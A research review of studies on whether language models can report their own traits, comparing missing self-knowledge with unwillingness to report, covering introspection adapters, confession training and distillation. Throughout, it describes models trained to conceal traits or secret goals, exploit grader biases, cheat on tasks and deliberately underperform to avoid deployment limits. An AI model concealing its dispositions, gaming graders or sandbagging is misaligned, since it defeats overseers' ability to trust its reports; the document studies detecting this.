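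The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both groups. It also contributed most to choosing in accurate reporters, but layer 49 did in inaccurate ones.

Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of that effect.

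The measure doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it could be very useful when nobody can check them. But it separates groups much better than individuals. The scores for accurate reporters have a standard deviation of 0.26, as large as the difference between the two groups' averages. If both sets of scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as good evidence of accurate reporting but a low score as only weak evidence against it. An adapter could report accurately despite a low score if it reached the right weights by some unrelated route.

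All the accurate reporters also start from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the 32 pairs repeat the comparison across imaginary people but not across independently trained models.

### A model that consults the fact and then denies it

None of the models in the study had learned to conceal anything, so a low score there suggests missing access. The score of a model like Model B would depend on how it misreports.

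Suppose the model subtracts 30 points from its true rate of yielding when it reports that rate. The report is false but still depends on the true rate, so the parts of the model that store the rate should matter both when it yields and when it reports. Attribution similarity could then be high. The same applies if the model tells the truth about low rates and denies high ones. In these cases, a high score would show that the report draws on the disposition but not that the report is accurate, and the inference Atkinson and colleagues draw from high scores would fail.

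Suppose Model B retrieves its rate and then replies "never" whatever the rate is. Changing the rate would change an intermediate step in the computation but not the answer. Attribution similarity measures effects on the answer, so Model B would probably score low, as Model A would.

Withholding should therefore leave a pattern with two parts: the process that writes the report depends on the true disposition, and a later step moves the output away from it. These are the results each kind of model should give:

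| Model | Middle of the report process depends on the true rate | Answer depends on the true rate | Answer with nothing at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporter | Yes | Yes | Still accurate |
| Missing access | No | No | Still wrong |
| Withholds by understating the rate | Yes | Yes, with an error | Becomes accurate |
| Withholds by always saying "never" | Yes | No | Becomes accurate |
| Has access but always says "never" from trained denial | Yes | No | Still "never" |

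The last column is necessary because the first two can mislead. Atkinson and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models (4 and 8 billion parameters) gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices. The weights behind those choices were random, so a clearly negative correlation suggests that information about the weights reached the reports but was partly reversed. This fits a report that depends on the truth and departs from it, even though nothing was at stake. The researchers have no settled explanation, but a fault in how the models turn preferences into numbers seems more likely than concealment.

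A probe would show only that the rate can be decoded, which would not establish the first column either. To establish it, researchers would have to change the stored rate and check whether later stages of the report process change with it. To find the step that moves the answer away from the true rate, they could block candidate steps one at a time, as Macar and colleagues did with the gates, and see whether blocking any of them makes the true rate appear. They would have to repeat the procedure on models that don't yield, to check whether blocking the step merely produces more admissions.

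The late checkpoint would be a good place to try this because its reports are already accurate. Researchers could train one copy to misstate certain preferences only when the prompt announces a penalty for revealing them, and another to misstate them always. Both copies would give the same false reports under the penalty. If removing the penalty restored accurate reports only in the first copy, researchers would have one model that withholds and one with trained denial, and could test whether the two differ internally.

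## Accurate reports after a small amount of training

Researchers can also give a model a little training and see whether its reports improve. Suppose Model B denies that it yields, and its developer trains it to describe unrelated habits, such as overusing lists. If it then describes its yielding correctly, the training examples can't have supplied that information, so it must already have been in the network. If its reports improve only after training on records of its own yielding, the training probably supplied the information.

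Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and their results suggest that the training supplied the information the models reported. Training on rates made the models' reports of rates more accurate, but did not improve their predictions when they could see the exact test items. Training on single prompts improved predictions of single responses, but not of rates. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

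Other methods have improved reports on traits that were not in the training examples.

### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues introduced introspection adapters, the added component that got correct descriptions from most of the AuditBench models. The method has four steps:

1. Start from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune many copies, each with a different known trait. One copy plays down fire risks, another brings up tidal pools in every conversation, and a third adds errors when someone asks it to fix spelling. The main adapter used six categories of trait, with about 100 copies in each.
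2. Attach the same small adapter to each copy in turn, ask general questions such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and train the adapter so that each copy describes its own trait. The copies' other weights stay fixed.
3. Try the adapter on copies held back from the previous step. Another language model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10, and further training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.
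4. Attach the finished adapter to a new model and ask it the same kind of question.

With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their trait correctly at least once, even though they had been trained not to confess it. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per run, identified the trait in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

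"At least once" is a lenient standard. If an adapter mentioned a certain fault in 3% of its answers regardless of the model, there would be a 95% chance of that fault appearing at least once in 100 answers. The average share of correct answers is better evidence. On AuditBench, this average was 40.5% for adapters trained without one category of harmless traits. The benchmark has 14 equally common traits, so an adapter that answered the same way for every model could average at most about 7%, assuming that each answer fits only one trait. The reports must therefore contain information about the particular model.

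The adapter also worked in part on a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated grader and to hide that it did so. With the adapter, the model admitted to exploiting 16 of the biases, compared with two without it. It never mentioned that the goal was to get high scores from the grader.

### What a small shared adapter can add

Every model gets the same adapter, so the adapter can't contain information about which model talks about tidal pools and which plays down fire risks. The models themselves must contain the information about their traits that makes their reports differ correctly, and the adapter can extract it.

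Whether the models could have reported it without the adapter is a separate question. Shenoy and colleagues think that adapters mostly bring out an ability the models already had, and their main evidence is how small an adapter can be. They tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The smallest standard adapter, called rank-1, changes the output of a weight matrix *W* from *Wx* to

*Wx* + *b*(*a* · *x*)

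where *x* is the incoming activations and *a* and *b* are two trained vectors. The adapter calculates one number, *a* · *x*, and adds the vector *b* in proportion to it. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full adapter, which had rank 16 and covered every layer. Even adding one fixed vector at layer 20 multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38.

A fixed vector can only move the model into a state in which the rest of the network produces the report, because the vector itself doesn't read anything from the activations. Shenoy and colleagues call this state an "introspection mode". Either removing a reluctance to admit traits or moving the model away from generic self-description could have this effect.

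The small amount of training is weaker evidence than it seems that the model already had the ability. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used a rank-1 adapter at a single layer to teach models new behaviours, such as taking economic risks. The models could then describe what they had learned in 56% to 100% of responses, depending on the task. So a tiny adapter can give a model something it didn't have before, perhaps because one small change in the right place connects two parts of the network that had never worked together.

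A better test of prior information uses traits that a model had before the adapter training. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, one that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it and one that passed off hard-coded test answers as real solutions. For each model, they made training copies that had the original trait plus a new one, and trained an adapter to report only the new traits. With these adapters, the two original models still described their old traits in 8% and 10% of answers. The rates were 22% and 26% when Shenoy and colleagues added the same traits after training the adapter, and 0% without an adapter.

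The training had not taught the adapters to report these traits. If anything, it discouraged such reports, since each example showed a model with the trait describing something else. But the 0% figure comes from models without an adapter, so it doesn't show how often the same adapters would cause a model to report these traits when it lacks them.

### Practice in admitting mistakes

Some training gives a model practice in admitting things without teaching it to describe its traits. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) describe one such method, self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a true and a false answer, making 770 short conversations. GPT-4.1 learned to give the assigned answer and then reply honestly when the user asked whether it was true.

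In each of four long test tasks, the system prompt gave the model a goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one, it had to tutor a user while getting a suspicious link to them. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had goals beyond helping the user.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for detecting a secret goal | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the goal recovered by follow-up questions | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

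The F1 score combines the share of secret goals that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. A perfect score is 1. The trained model falsely admitted to a secret goal in at most 1% of cases, so it had not simply become more likely to confess whether or not it had a secret goal.

The prompt states the goal, so the model has access to it, and the training must have changed the model's willingness to reveal it. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. They trained one version to call these answers false, which was correct, and another to call them true, which matched what the model apparently believed. The first version mostly lost the ability to disclose secret goals, while the second kept much of it. The model seems to carry over a habit of reporting what it believes.

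The model may also have become worse at keeping secrets because it became worse at following its system prompt. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the disclosures but was not the main cause.

Training isn't always necessary for an accurate report. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed every detail of its secret goals when the researchers wrote the opening words of its reply, although it revealed far fewer when they also gave it a harmless cover story. This is direct evidence that the model already had access to its goals, but those goals were in its prompt. Li and colleagues warn that a model might pursue a goal it acquired in training without being able to put it into words, in which case their method would have no withheld knowledge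 to draw out.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's confession training, which rewards a separate confession only for honesty, also targets the model's willingness to report accurately. The model keeps the reward for its answer even if it confesses to cheating. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of getting away with cheating, cheating is the better way to earn the reward for the answer. In the confession, a denial might also fool the grader half the time, but an honest admission can point to the cheating itself. If the grader can verify such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

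In one experiment, the grader was deliberately chosen to be bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader became worse at catching these failures in the answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using kinds of misbehaviour that the run had not covered. Training made the model much more likely to say which requirement it had broken when it had misbehaved, but changed its confessions little when it had not. An admission therefore became a better sign of actual misbehaviour, as we would expect if the model had been withholding what it knew before training.

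The model confessed less often when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. Training that makes a model more willing to confess should leave this gap, because a confused model may not know that it did anything wrong.

Confessions got worse on one evaluation, where the model had a reason to underperform because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. It may have withheld its motive or had no access to it.

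A confession concerns a conversation that the model can still read, whereas Model A's 40% would not appear in any single conversation. A different model that read the same conversation might write an equally accurate confession. Barak and colleagues say they want to compare a model's confessions about its own conversations with its confessions about another model's. Until someone does, accurate confessions are weak evidence of introspective access.

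### Task-specific self-reports

The method that Kutsyk and Zieliński published in July 2026 trains a new adapter for each model under examination, using the data on which someone fine-tuned that model. They first calculate a direction for the hidden behaviour:

*v* = average activations on the fine-tuning prompts − average activations on ordinary prompts

Then they train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to *v* while the model answers general questions about itself that never mention the behaviour. A second constraint keeps the model writing ordinary English, because a model pushed towards switching to French may just answer in French.

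They compared this method with introspection adapters on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour:

| | Task-specific adapters | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct report in at least one of five answers | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that claimed a behaviour the model didn't have | 29% | 59% |

Two controls show that the reports depend on what the model has learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced *v* with a direction of the same length but random orientation, none of 500 answers was correct. They also tested versions of the French-switching model saved during its fine-tuning. At most 8% of answers were correct before the model had properly acquired the habit, and more than half were correct afterward. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the adapter wasn't just repeating their contents.

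However, the researchers use examples of the behaviour to find its direction, then train the model to keep that direction active while it reports. This resembles training on records of the trait itself, so a correct report shows that the information was in the activations, but not that the model could have used it unaided before training.

The comparison also shows that a failed report is weak evidence that a model lacks information about itself. With the introspection adapter, one version of a model that habitually inserted French phrases reported the habit correctly on every question. Another version, which differed only in its fine-tuning settings, did so on only 10% of questions. Someone who tested only the second version could have wrongly concluded that it had no information about its habit.

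### A new route from information to report

An adapter might remove a model's reluctance to report, whether that reluctance comes from a motive or from trained denial. It might also create a new connection between the information and the report. Experiments with altered activations show that training can create such a connection, because the models have no evident reason to hide the alteration.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether their computation had just been altered. Their answers had a 50.07% chance of correctly ranking a random altered run against a random unaltered one, which is no better than guessing. Yet in the two models tested most carefully, a probe on the activations classified runs as altered or unaltered with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned for this task correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered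 runs, although the alterations were new to it.

Fine-tuning had connected information in the activations to the answer. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model's results might conclude that it had known all along and been unwilling to say so. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that had not been fine-tuned, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence reflected a little of this information, ranking altered and unaltered runs correctly 64.7% of the time.

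In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained a Llama model with only a billion parameters to say which of ten sentences they had altered. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training with random noise instead of meaningful concepts raised accuracy to only 14.9%, so practice with the question was not enough without suitable examples.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to a task outside the training, identifying which of two sentences had the stronger alteration. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. With the most favourable settings, it rose from 49.9% to 100%. The model clearly learned something that applied to the new task, though not reliably.

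The introspection adapters may also have given models access to information about themselves that they lacked. Shenoy and colleagues applied them to Qwen3 models with traits that had been held out of the adapters' training. Without an adapter, these models described their traits in less than 10% of answers at every size. With one, the largest did so in 77.3%. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, and many of the traits were as harmless as mentioning tidal pools, so a motive to avoid consequences is unlikely to explain the low rates. The models may have lacked access to the information, or they may have answered a vague question with a generic self-description.

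*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a 2026 post, reports a small experiment that points the other way. Steering some of the same Llama models with a vector for the role of a spy matched the adapter's detection rate, even though the vector came from role-play prompts that had nothing to do with the models' traits. If changing the role is enough, the route may already have been there. But some of these reports could be the models displaying their traits rather than reporting them. For example, one model trained to structure explanations as a circular journey said that its conversations bring the user "full circle".

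### Invented traits

Introspection adapters often make models claim traits they don't have, especially when they have no implanted trait. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison, the adapter failed almost completely on two behaviours, with at least 99% of answers confidently describing some other behaviour. Even correct reports often included an invented trigger. For example, a model might correctly say that it switches to French but falsely add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish.

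False claims matter most when the evidence is a difference in admission rates. The UK AI Security Institute made two models that deliberately underperform, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, the two models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other bad traits.

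If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, a single claim of doing so would raise the probability for that model from 10% to about 19%. The claims were also wrong in their details. A typical claim, which copied the pattern of the adapter's training examples, was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a success.

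Those training examples also weaken the inference that the models had introspective access before training. Unlike the main adapter, this one was trained on models that underperform, so the reports were on a trait related to its training. With only two target models, the difference could come from some other feature they share with the training examples. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no harmless version of Llama 70B to use as a control.

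An adapter's reports also depend on the kinds of traits it was trained on. When the researchers added models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, to the training set, the average share of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the adapter had become less inclined to report harmful behaviour. The AuditBench models contained the same information as before, so a change in the admission rate doesn't necessarily mean a change in introspective access.

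### Controls for reluctance

Several controls could help show whether training removed a model's reluctance to report accurately or gave it introspective access it had lacked. The table lists the result each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

| Control | Training removes reluctance | Training builds a route |
|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter on the same trait descriptions, but pair them with the wrong models | Reports on new models still improve | No improvement |
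| Train only on admitting factual mistakes | Reports of implanted traits improve | Little or no improvement |
| Apply the adapter to models that never learned to deny their trait | Little improvement | As much improvement as in models that deny it |

The wrong pairings would give a model just as much practice in saying that it has unusual traits without helping it find out which ones it has. Singh and colleagues used a similar control when they shuffled the moral labels in their tests of introspection. But wrong pairings also teach a model to ignore its own traits, which could damage any access to them it already had. A milder version would train only the opening of the reply, such as "One unusual thing about me is", and let the model complete the rest.

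In a related test on their French-switching model, Kutsyk and Zieliński left out the training towards *v* but kept the rest. The share of answers that correctly described the habit in English fell from 16.6% to 4.8%. Practice with the questions was therefore much less effective without the training that linked it to the behaviour.

For the second control, researchers could give the AuditBench models the training that Li and colleagues used. That training consists of simple questions and admissions, so it provides no practice in finding a trait. If the models then described their traits accurately, they probably had access beforehand. A failure to do so would be weaker evidence that they lacked access, because the habit of admitting mistakes might not have extended to traits.

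The third control could compare AuditBench models from before and after their training against confession. Some of the earlier versions confess readily, which leaves an adapter little to improve. Earlier versions that don't confess, even though nobody has taught them to deny anything, are more useful. If an adapter helps them as much as it helps the later versions, reluctance can't explain most of its effect.

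Each control also needs models without the trait, including some with only harmless fine-tuning, to show whether false claims increase. Before any training, researchers should question the original model when it has nothing at stake, or write the opening words of its reply. An accurate report at that point would show that the model already had introspective access.

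## How confusing the two causes distorts transfer studies

A transfer study compares a model's scores on held-out traits before and after training. If the score is discrimination (access times willingness), training can raise it by increasing either factor. The model may also be less willing to admit the held-out traits than the training traits. For example, it might readily admit that it overuses lists but deny that it yields to users.

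The table illustrates three mistakes with invented numbers. Willingness is 1 for harmless traits throughout, and a single figure means that training did not change that value.

| Mistaken conclusion | Access to all traits | Willingness on costly traits | Score on harmless traits | Score on costly traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model still lacks access to costly traits" | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
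| "Training gave the model new self-knowledge" | 0.8 | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| "The model is now honest about itself" | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0 |

### Failed transfer read as missing access

In the top row, training doubles the model's access to every trait. But for traits it is reluctant to report, its willingness is 0.25, so the score is only a quarter of its access and could not exceed 0.25 even with perfect access. Researchers who train the model on harmless traits and test it on these see the score rise from 0.1 to 0.2, while the harmless score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. They wrongly conclude that the new self-knowledge hardly extends beyond harmless traits.

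A gain that small is also easy to miss. Suppose the researchers test 50 models that have a trait they have a motive to hide and 50 that don't have the trait, and that models without access say "yes" 10% of the time. If the tests before and after training are independent, the standard error of the gain is about 9 percentage points. A true gain of 10 points would usually not be statistically significant, and the researchers would report no transfer.

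Reluctance has lowered scores in experiments on introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Someone who tested only the reluctant versions could have attributed their low scores to missing introspective access.

Transfer can also fail because of the training method. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained an add-on much like an introspection adapter and found that it memorized its training models within 300 steps. Its rate of correct descriptions on the AuditBench models peaked early and then slipped. Adding artificial training models, each made by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models, raised the final rate by 4.7 percentage points. Because the AuditBench models have learned to deny their traits, researchers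 could easily have mistaken the add-on's poor generalization for concealment.

### Successful transfer read as new self-knowledge

In the middle row, the model's access is 0.8 both before and after training, and training only makes it more willing to admit traits it has an incentive to hide. Its score on those traits triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Researchers who assume the model was always willing to admit them will conclude that its access tripled.

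Each factor must be at least as high as the score, so access and willingness are both at least 0.6 after training. Before training, either could have been as low as 0.2, so the scores don't show which one rose.

This ambiguity didn't arise when GPT-4.1 disclosed its secret goals to Li and colleagues, because its prompt stated those goals. When a model acquires a trait in fine-tuning, nobody knows in advance whether it has introspective access to that trait.

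A developer who makes this mistake, believing that the training built self-knowledge, will expect too much from it when deciding what to do next. Suppose the model has an incentive to misreport some other trait, and its access to that trait is only 0.1. Raising its willingness from 0.25 to 0.75 lifts the score from 0.025 to 0.075, which is still too low to be useful.

### Success on harmless traits read as general honesty

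In the bottom row, the model reports harmless held-out traits well but never admits one that would count against it. If the test contains only harmless traits, the developer sees a score of 0.8 and may start to trust the model's denials.

Adding more harmless traits narrows the margin of error around 0.8, from about 18 percentage points with 20 traits to about 2 with 2,000, but it can't show whether the model is less willing to admit costly traits. A model equally willing to admit both kinds would produce the same 0.8 with the same margins, because answers about harmless traits don't depend on willingness to admit costly ones.

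The developer would learn more from asking about five traits that the model could have a motive to hide than from asking about 2,000 harmless ones. If the model reported the five at the same rate of 0.8, independently of one another, it would deny all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Perez and Long proposed holding back whole categories of question from training, but this does not guard against confusing the two causes if every category is harmless. The held-out traits are then new in content, but the model has no more reason to hide them than the traits it was trained on. Results on harmless traits could support a conclusion about traits a model has reason to hide only if researchers already knew that the model was equally willing to report both.

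### Fine-tuning models on their own behaviour

The fine-tuning experiments by Blandfort and Pawar look at first like a plain case of failed transfer. They built three kinds of training data from a model's own answers:

- **Rates.** The model reads several example questions and says in how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes".
- **Differences.** It reads the same kind of examples and says how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical language model.
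- **Single responses.** It reads one prompt and predicts a property of its own reply, such as the second word. This follows the method of Binder and colleagues and uses 30,000 examples.

The table shows the effects of training on single responses. The self-report column gives the average correlation between a model's reported rates and its measured rates on the behavioural evaluations.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Always guessing the most common answer | Self-reports of rates |
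|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

The accuracy column shows that all four models improved on categories of behaviour held back from the training, so the training wasn't too weak to teach them anything. The models come from different developers, so a quirk of one model can't explain the result either.

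The design doesn't fully separate access from willingness, because reporting a rate differs from reporting a feature of a single response in two ways. A rate covers many situations instead of one, and some rates are embarrassing to admit, unlike the second word of a reply. On the forbidden-tools evaluation, the models trained on single responses gave no usable self-reports before or after training, which is compatible with any amount of access.

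Exam accuracy is a better test because a model has little reason to hide how well it does in chemistry. The self-reports also had plenty of room to improve, since the average accuracy of other models predicts a model's own at about +0.8. Yet Gemma's self-reports went from +0.23 to +0.16, and DeepSeek's from −0.13 to +0.08. Reluctance is an unlikely explanation for scores that low on a harmless subject. Although they come from only two models, these results support the view that access to single responses doesn't give a model access to rates.

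Training on rates raises a different problem, because it changes the behaviour the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They call this the acquiescence gap, and it varies from model to model much more than the plain rates do. After training, they measured the gaps again. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps in 40 held-out categories.

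| Model | Before training | After, compared with new behaviour | After, compared with old behaviour | Size of the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

A study that did not remeasure the behaviour would have overstated Qwen's self-knowledge and understated Llama's. On these figures, Llama's predictions match its new behaviour more closely than its old. Blandfort and Pawar single out Llama as partly describing the model it used to be, but that description fits Qwen better.

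They also controlled for models becoming more typical. After training on rates, Gemma's self-reports of demographic bias improved by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models, which doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports, also predicted Gemma's bias better than before, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that typicality can't explain. The other three models kept gains of 0.07 to 0.14. Llama's gain from training on single responses disappeared under this control.

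Blandfort and Pawar write that self-reports on forbidden tools remain a constant denial after every kind of fine-tuning, but their detailed results contain an exception. After training on rates, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose from 0 to +0.35. The correlation for its predictions from the exact test items fell from +0.51 to −0.13 at the same time, so it is hard to call this a gain in self-knowledge. The training may have weakened the denial while damaging whatever the model had been using to make its predictions.

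### Training models to report their preferences

Transfer succeeded in an experiment where the models had nothing to hide. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 imaginary people. They then trained the models to state the preferences of 50 of these people and tested them on the other 50. In a last experiment, they tested the models on 100 new people whose preferences no one had specified, so the models relied on their own assumptions.

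| Correlation between reported preferences and choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted preferences, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own assumptions, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own assumptions, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the implanted preferences, the separate conversations rule out inference from recent choices, and the random weights rule out guessing from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which had never seen the choices, the same questions. Their answers correlated with the implanted preferences at only 0.10 and −0.01. Testing on different people rules out memorized reports.

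Reluctance is also unlikely to explain inaccurate reports of preferences as harmless as a taste for high ceilings. If willingness was close to 1 throughout, the rise from 0.54 to 0.74 reflects better access, or perhaps better use of the answer scale, which ran from −100 to 100.

The models' own assumptions are weaker evidence, because common sense can shape both what a model chooses for a new person and what it reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* suggests this is why most Qwen3 models described their choices better than chance before any fine-tuning. A researcher could test for this by checking whether GPT-4o's reports match its own choices better than they match GPT-4o-mini's.

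Plunkett and colleagues add that they didn't test whether the models introspect. The training that implanted a preference might also have implanted a tendency to report it correctly. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. Either would count as access in this report.

The models were probably willing to report their preferences, so the experiment isolates access well. For the same reason, it can't show how a model would report something when doing so worked against its goals. Plunkett and colleagues hope that such training could help AI systems report dangerous influences on their choices, such as a motive to seek power. Their results support the idea that training can improve access, but their hope also depends on a power-seeking model being as willing to report that motive as a preference about ceilings. Testing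 with harmless held-out preferences can't show whether it would be.

### Concealment or lost access in models that learned to deny

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, encountered the same ambiguity with the AuditBench models. They trained new models to imitate the AuditBench models' answers to ordinary requests, then asked the new models about the hidden traits. When the original model had learned denial only by imitating evasive replies, the new model admitted the trait in 65% of answers, averaged over the best result from each training run. When the original had also been trained with confessions as examples of what to avoid, the figure was 7%.

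The harsher training may have taught the original models a stronger habit of concealment, which the new models picked up. Or it may have destroyed the original models' access to their traits, leaving no self-knowledge to pass on. Prasanna and colleagues note that the two explanations "predict the same thing", namely fewer confessions.

To separate lost access from concealment, Prasanna and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's activations into text. It named the hidden trait 32% to 41% of the time for the original models with milder training, and 5% to 6% of the time for those with harsher training. This favours lost access, the explanation they tentatively prefer. However, some new models confessed increasingly often during training, then less often, even when they imitated the harshly trained originals. That would make sense if they learned the trait first and the concealment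 later. The harsher training also made the original models give strange and sometimes incoherent answers to ordinary requests, so it may have damaged more than their self-knowledge.

The control for false confessions was a new model that imitated an original model with no hidden trait. For 12 of the 14 traits, it falsely reported having the trait in at most 1.5% of answers. For self-promotion and fostering emotional attachment, the rate was as high as 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, it often made up one about keeping users engaged. Without this control, researchers who tested only those two traits would have mistaken these false reports for admissions.

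### A design that varies access and willingness separately

A better transfer study would use models with implanted traits and control both factors from the start. AuditBench is the closest existing example. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, even after being trained not to confess, models that had learned their trait from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned it from demonstrations. But the benchmark has no baseline of harmless or freely admitted traits.

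Researchers could fill these gaps by making six versions of a model for each trait. Three would have good introspective access to the trait and three would have poor access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* shows that this is possible, since its early and late checkpoints made similar choices but described them very differently. In each group of three, one version would get no denial training, one would learn to deny the trait only when the prompt includes a penalty warning, and one would learn to deny it always. Ten traits would require 60 models, about as many as AuditBench has.

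The study would also need the following:

- **Matched traits.** Each costly trait gets a harmless partner of the same form. One model might end its recipes with a remark about tides and another by playing down an allergy risk. Before any denial training, the researchers keep only pairs that models report equally well when nothing is at stake.
- **Models without the trait.** These get the same denial training and the same questions, so that the researchers can count false admissions.
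- **A low-cost condition.** The researchers ask about costly traits again after removing the penalty, without giving the model any new information about itself.
- **An internal measure.** They change the stored trait inside the network and check whether the process that writes the report changes with it.

Researchers running transfer studies should also confirm that their models have the access they are supposed to have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of implanted-trait models and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They therefore built 13 models that mention the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. They also wrote control questions in the same format, such as asking a model trained to believe that the user is female whether it knows the user's age.

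The low-cost condition makes it possible to estimate both factors. If removing the penalty brings willingness to 1, the score in that condition equals access, and dividing the ordinary score by it gives willingness. Applied to the three invented cases, this recovers the numbers that the ordinary scores concealed:

| Case | Ordinary score on costly traits | Score without the penalty (access) | Ratio (willingness) |
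|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer seems to fail | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Transfer seems to succeed | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 → 0.75 |
| Only harmless traits tested | 0 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0 |

This calculation would be wrong if the model kept denying traits out of habit after the promise. If that habit still blocked half of the admissions, a model with access of 0.8 would score only 0.4 without the penalty. Comparing this score with the one on the matched harmless traits would reveal the problem, because the model would score 0.8 on those.

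### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the predictions for four pure cases. "High" and "low" refer to discrimination, and "report training" means training on harmless traits only. In the generic self-description row, the model has introspective access but takes the question to be about AI assistants in general.

| Explanation | Harmless traits | Costly traits | Costly traits after report training | Costly traits, no penalty | Costly traits, asked how it differs from other assistants | Report process depends on the trait |
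|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access | Low | Low | Rises if training builds access | Low | Low | No |
| Strategic misreporting | High | Low | Low | High | Low | Yes |
| Trained denial | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Generic self-description | Low | Low | Rises if training makes the model answer about itself | Low | High | No |

Strategic misreporting and trained denial produce the same results in every condition except when researchers remove the penalty. A study without that condition can show that a model withholds information, but not whether it does so because of the consequences.

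On traits that are damaging to admit, missing access and trained denial give the same results except in how scores respond to report training, and that response is an unreliable guide. If training fails to build access, scores stay low under both explanations. If it weakens the denial, as practice in admitting mistakes did in Li and colleagues' study, scores rise under both. Telling the two explanations apart requires the harmless traits or the internal measure.

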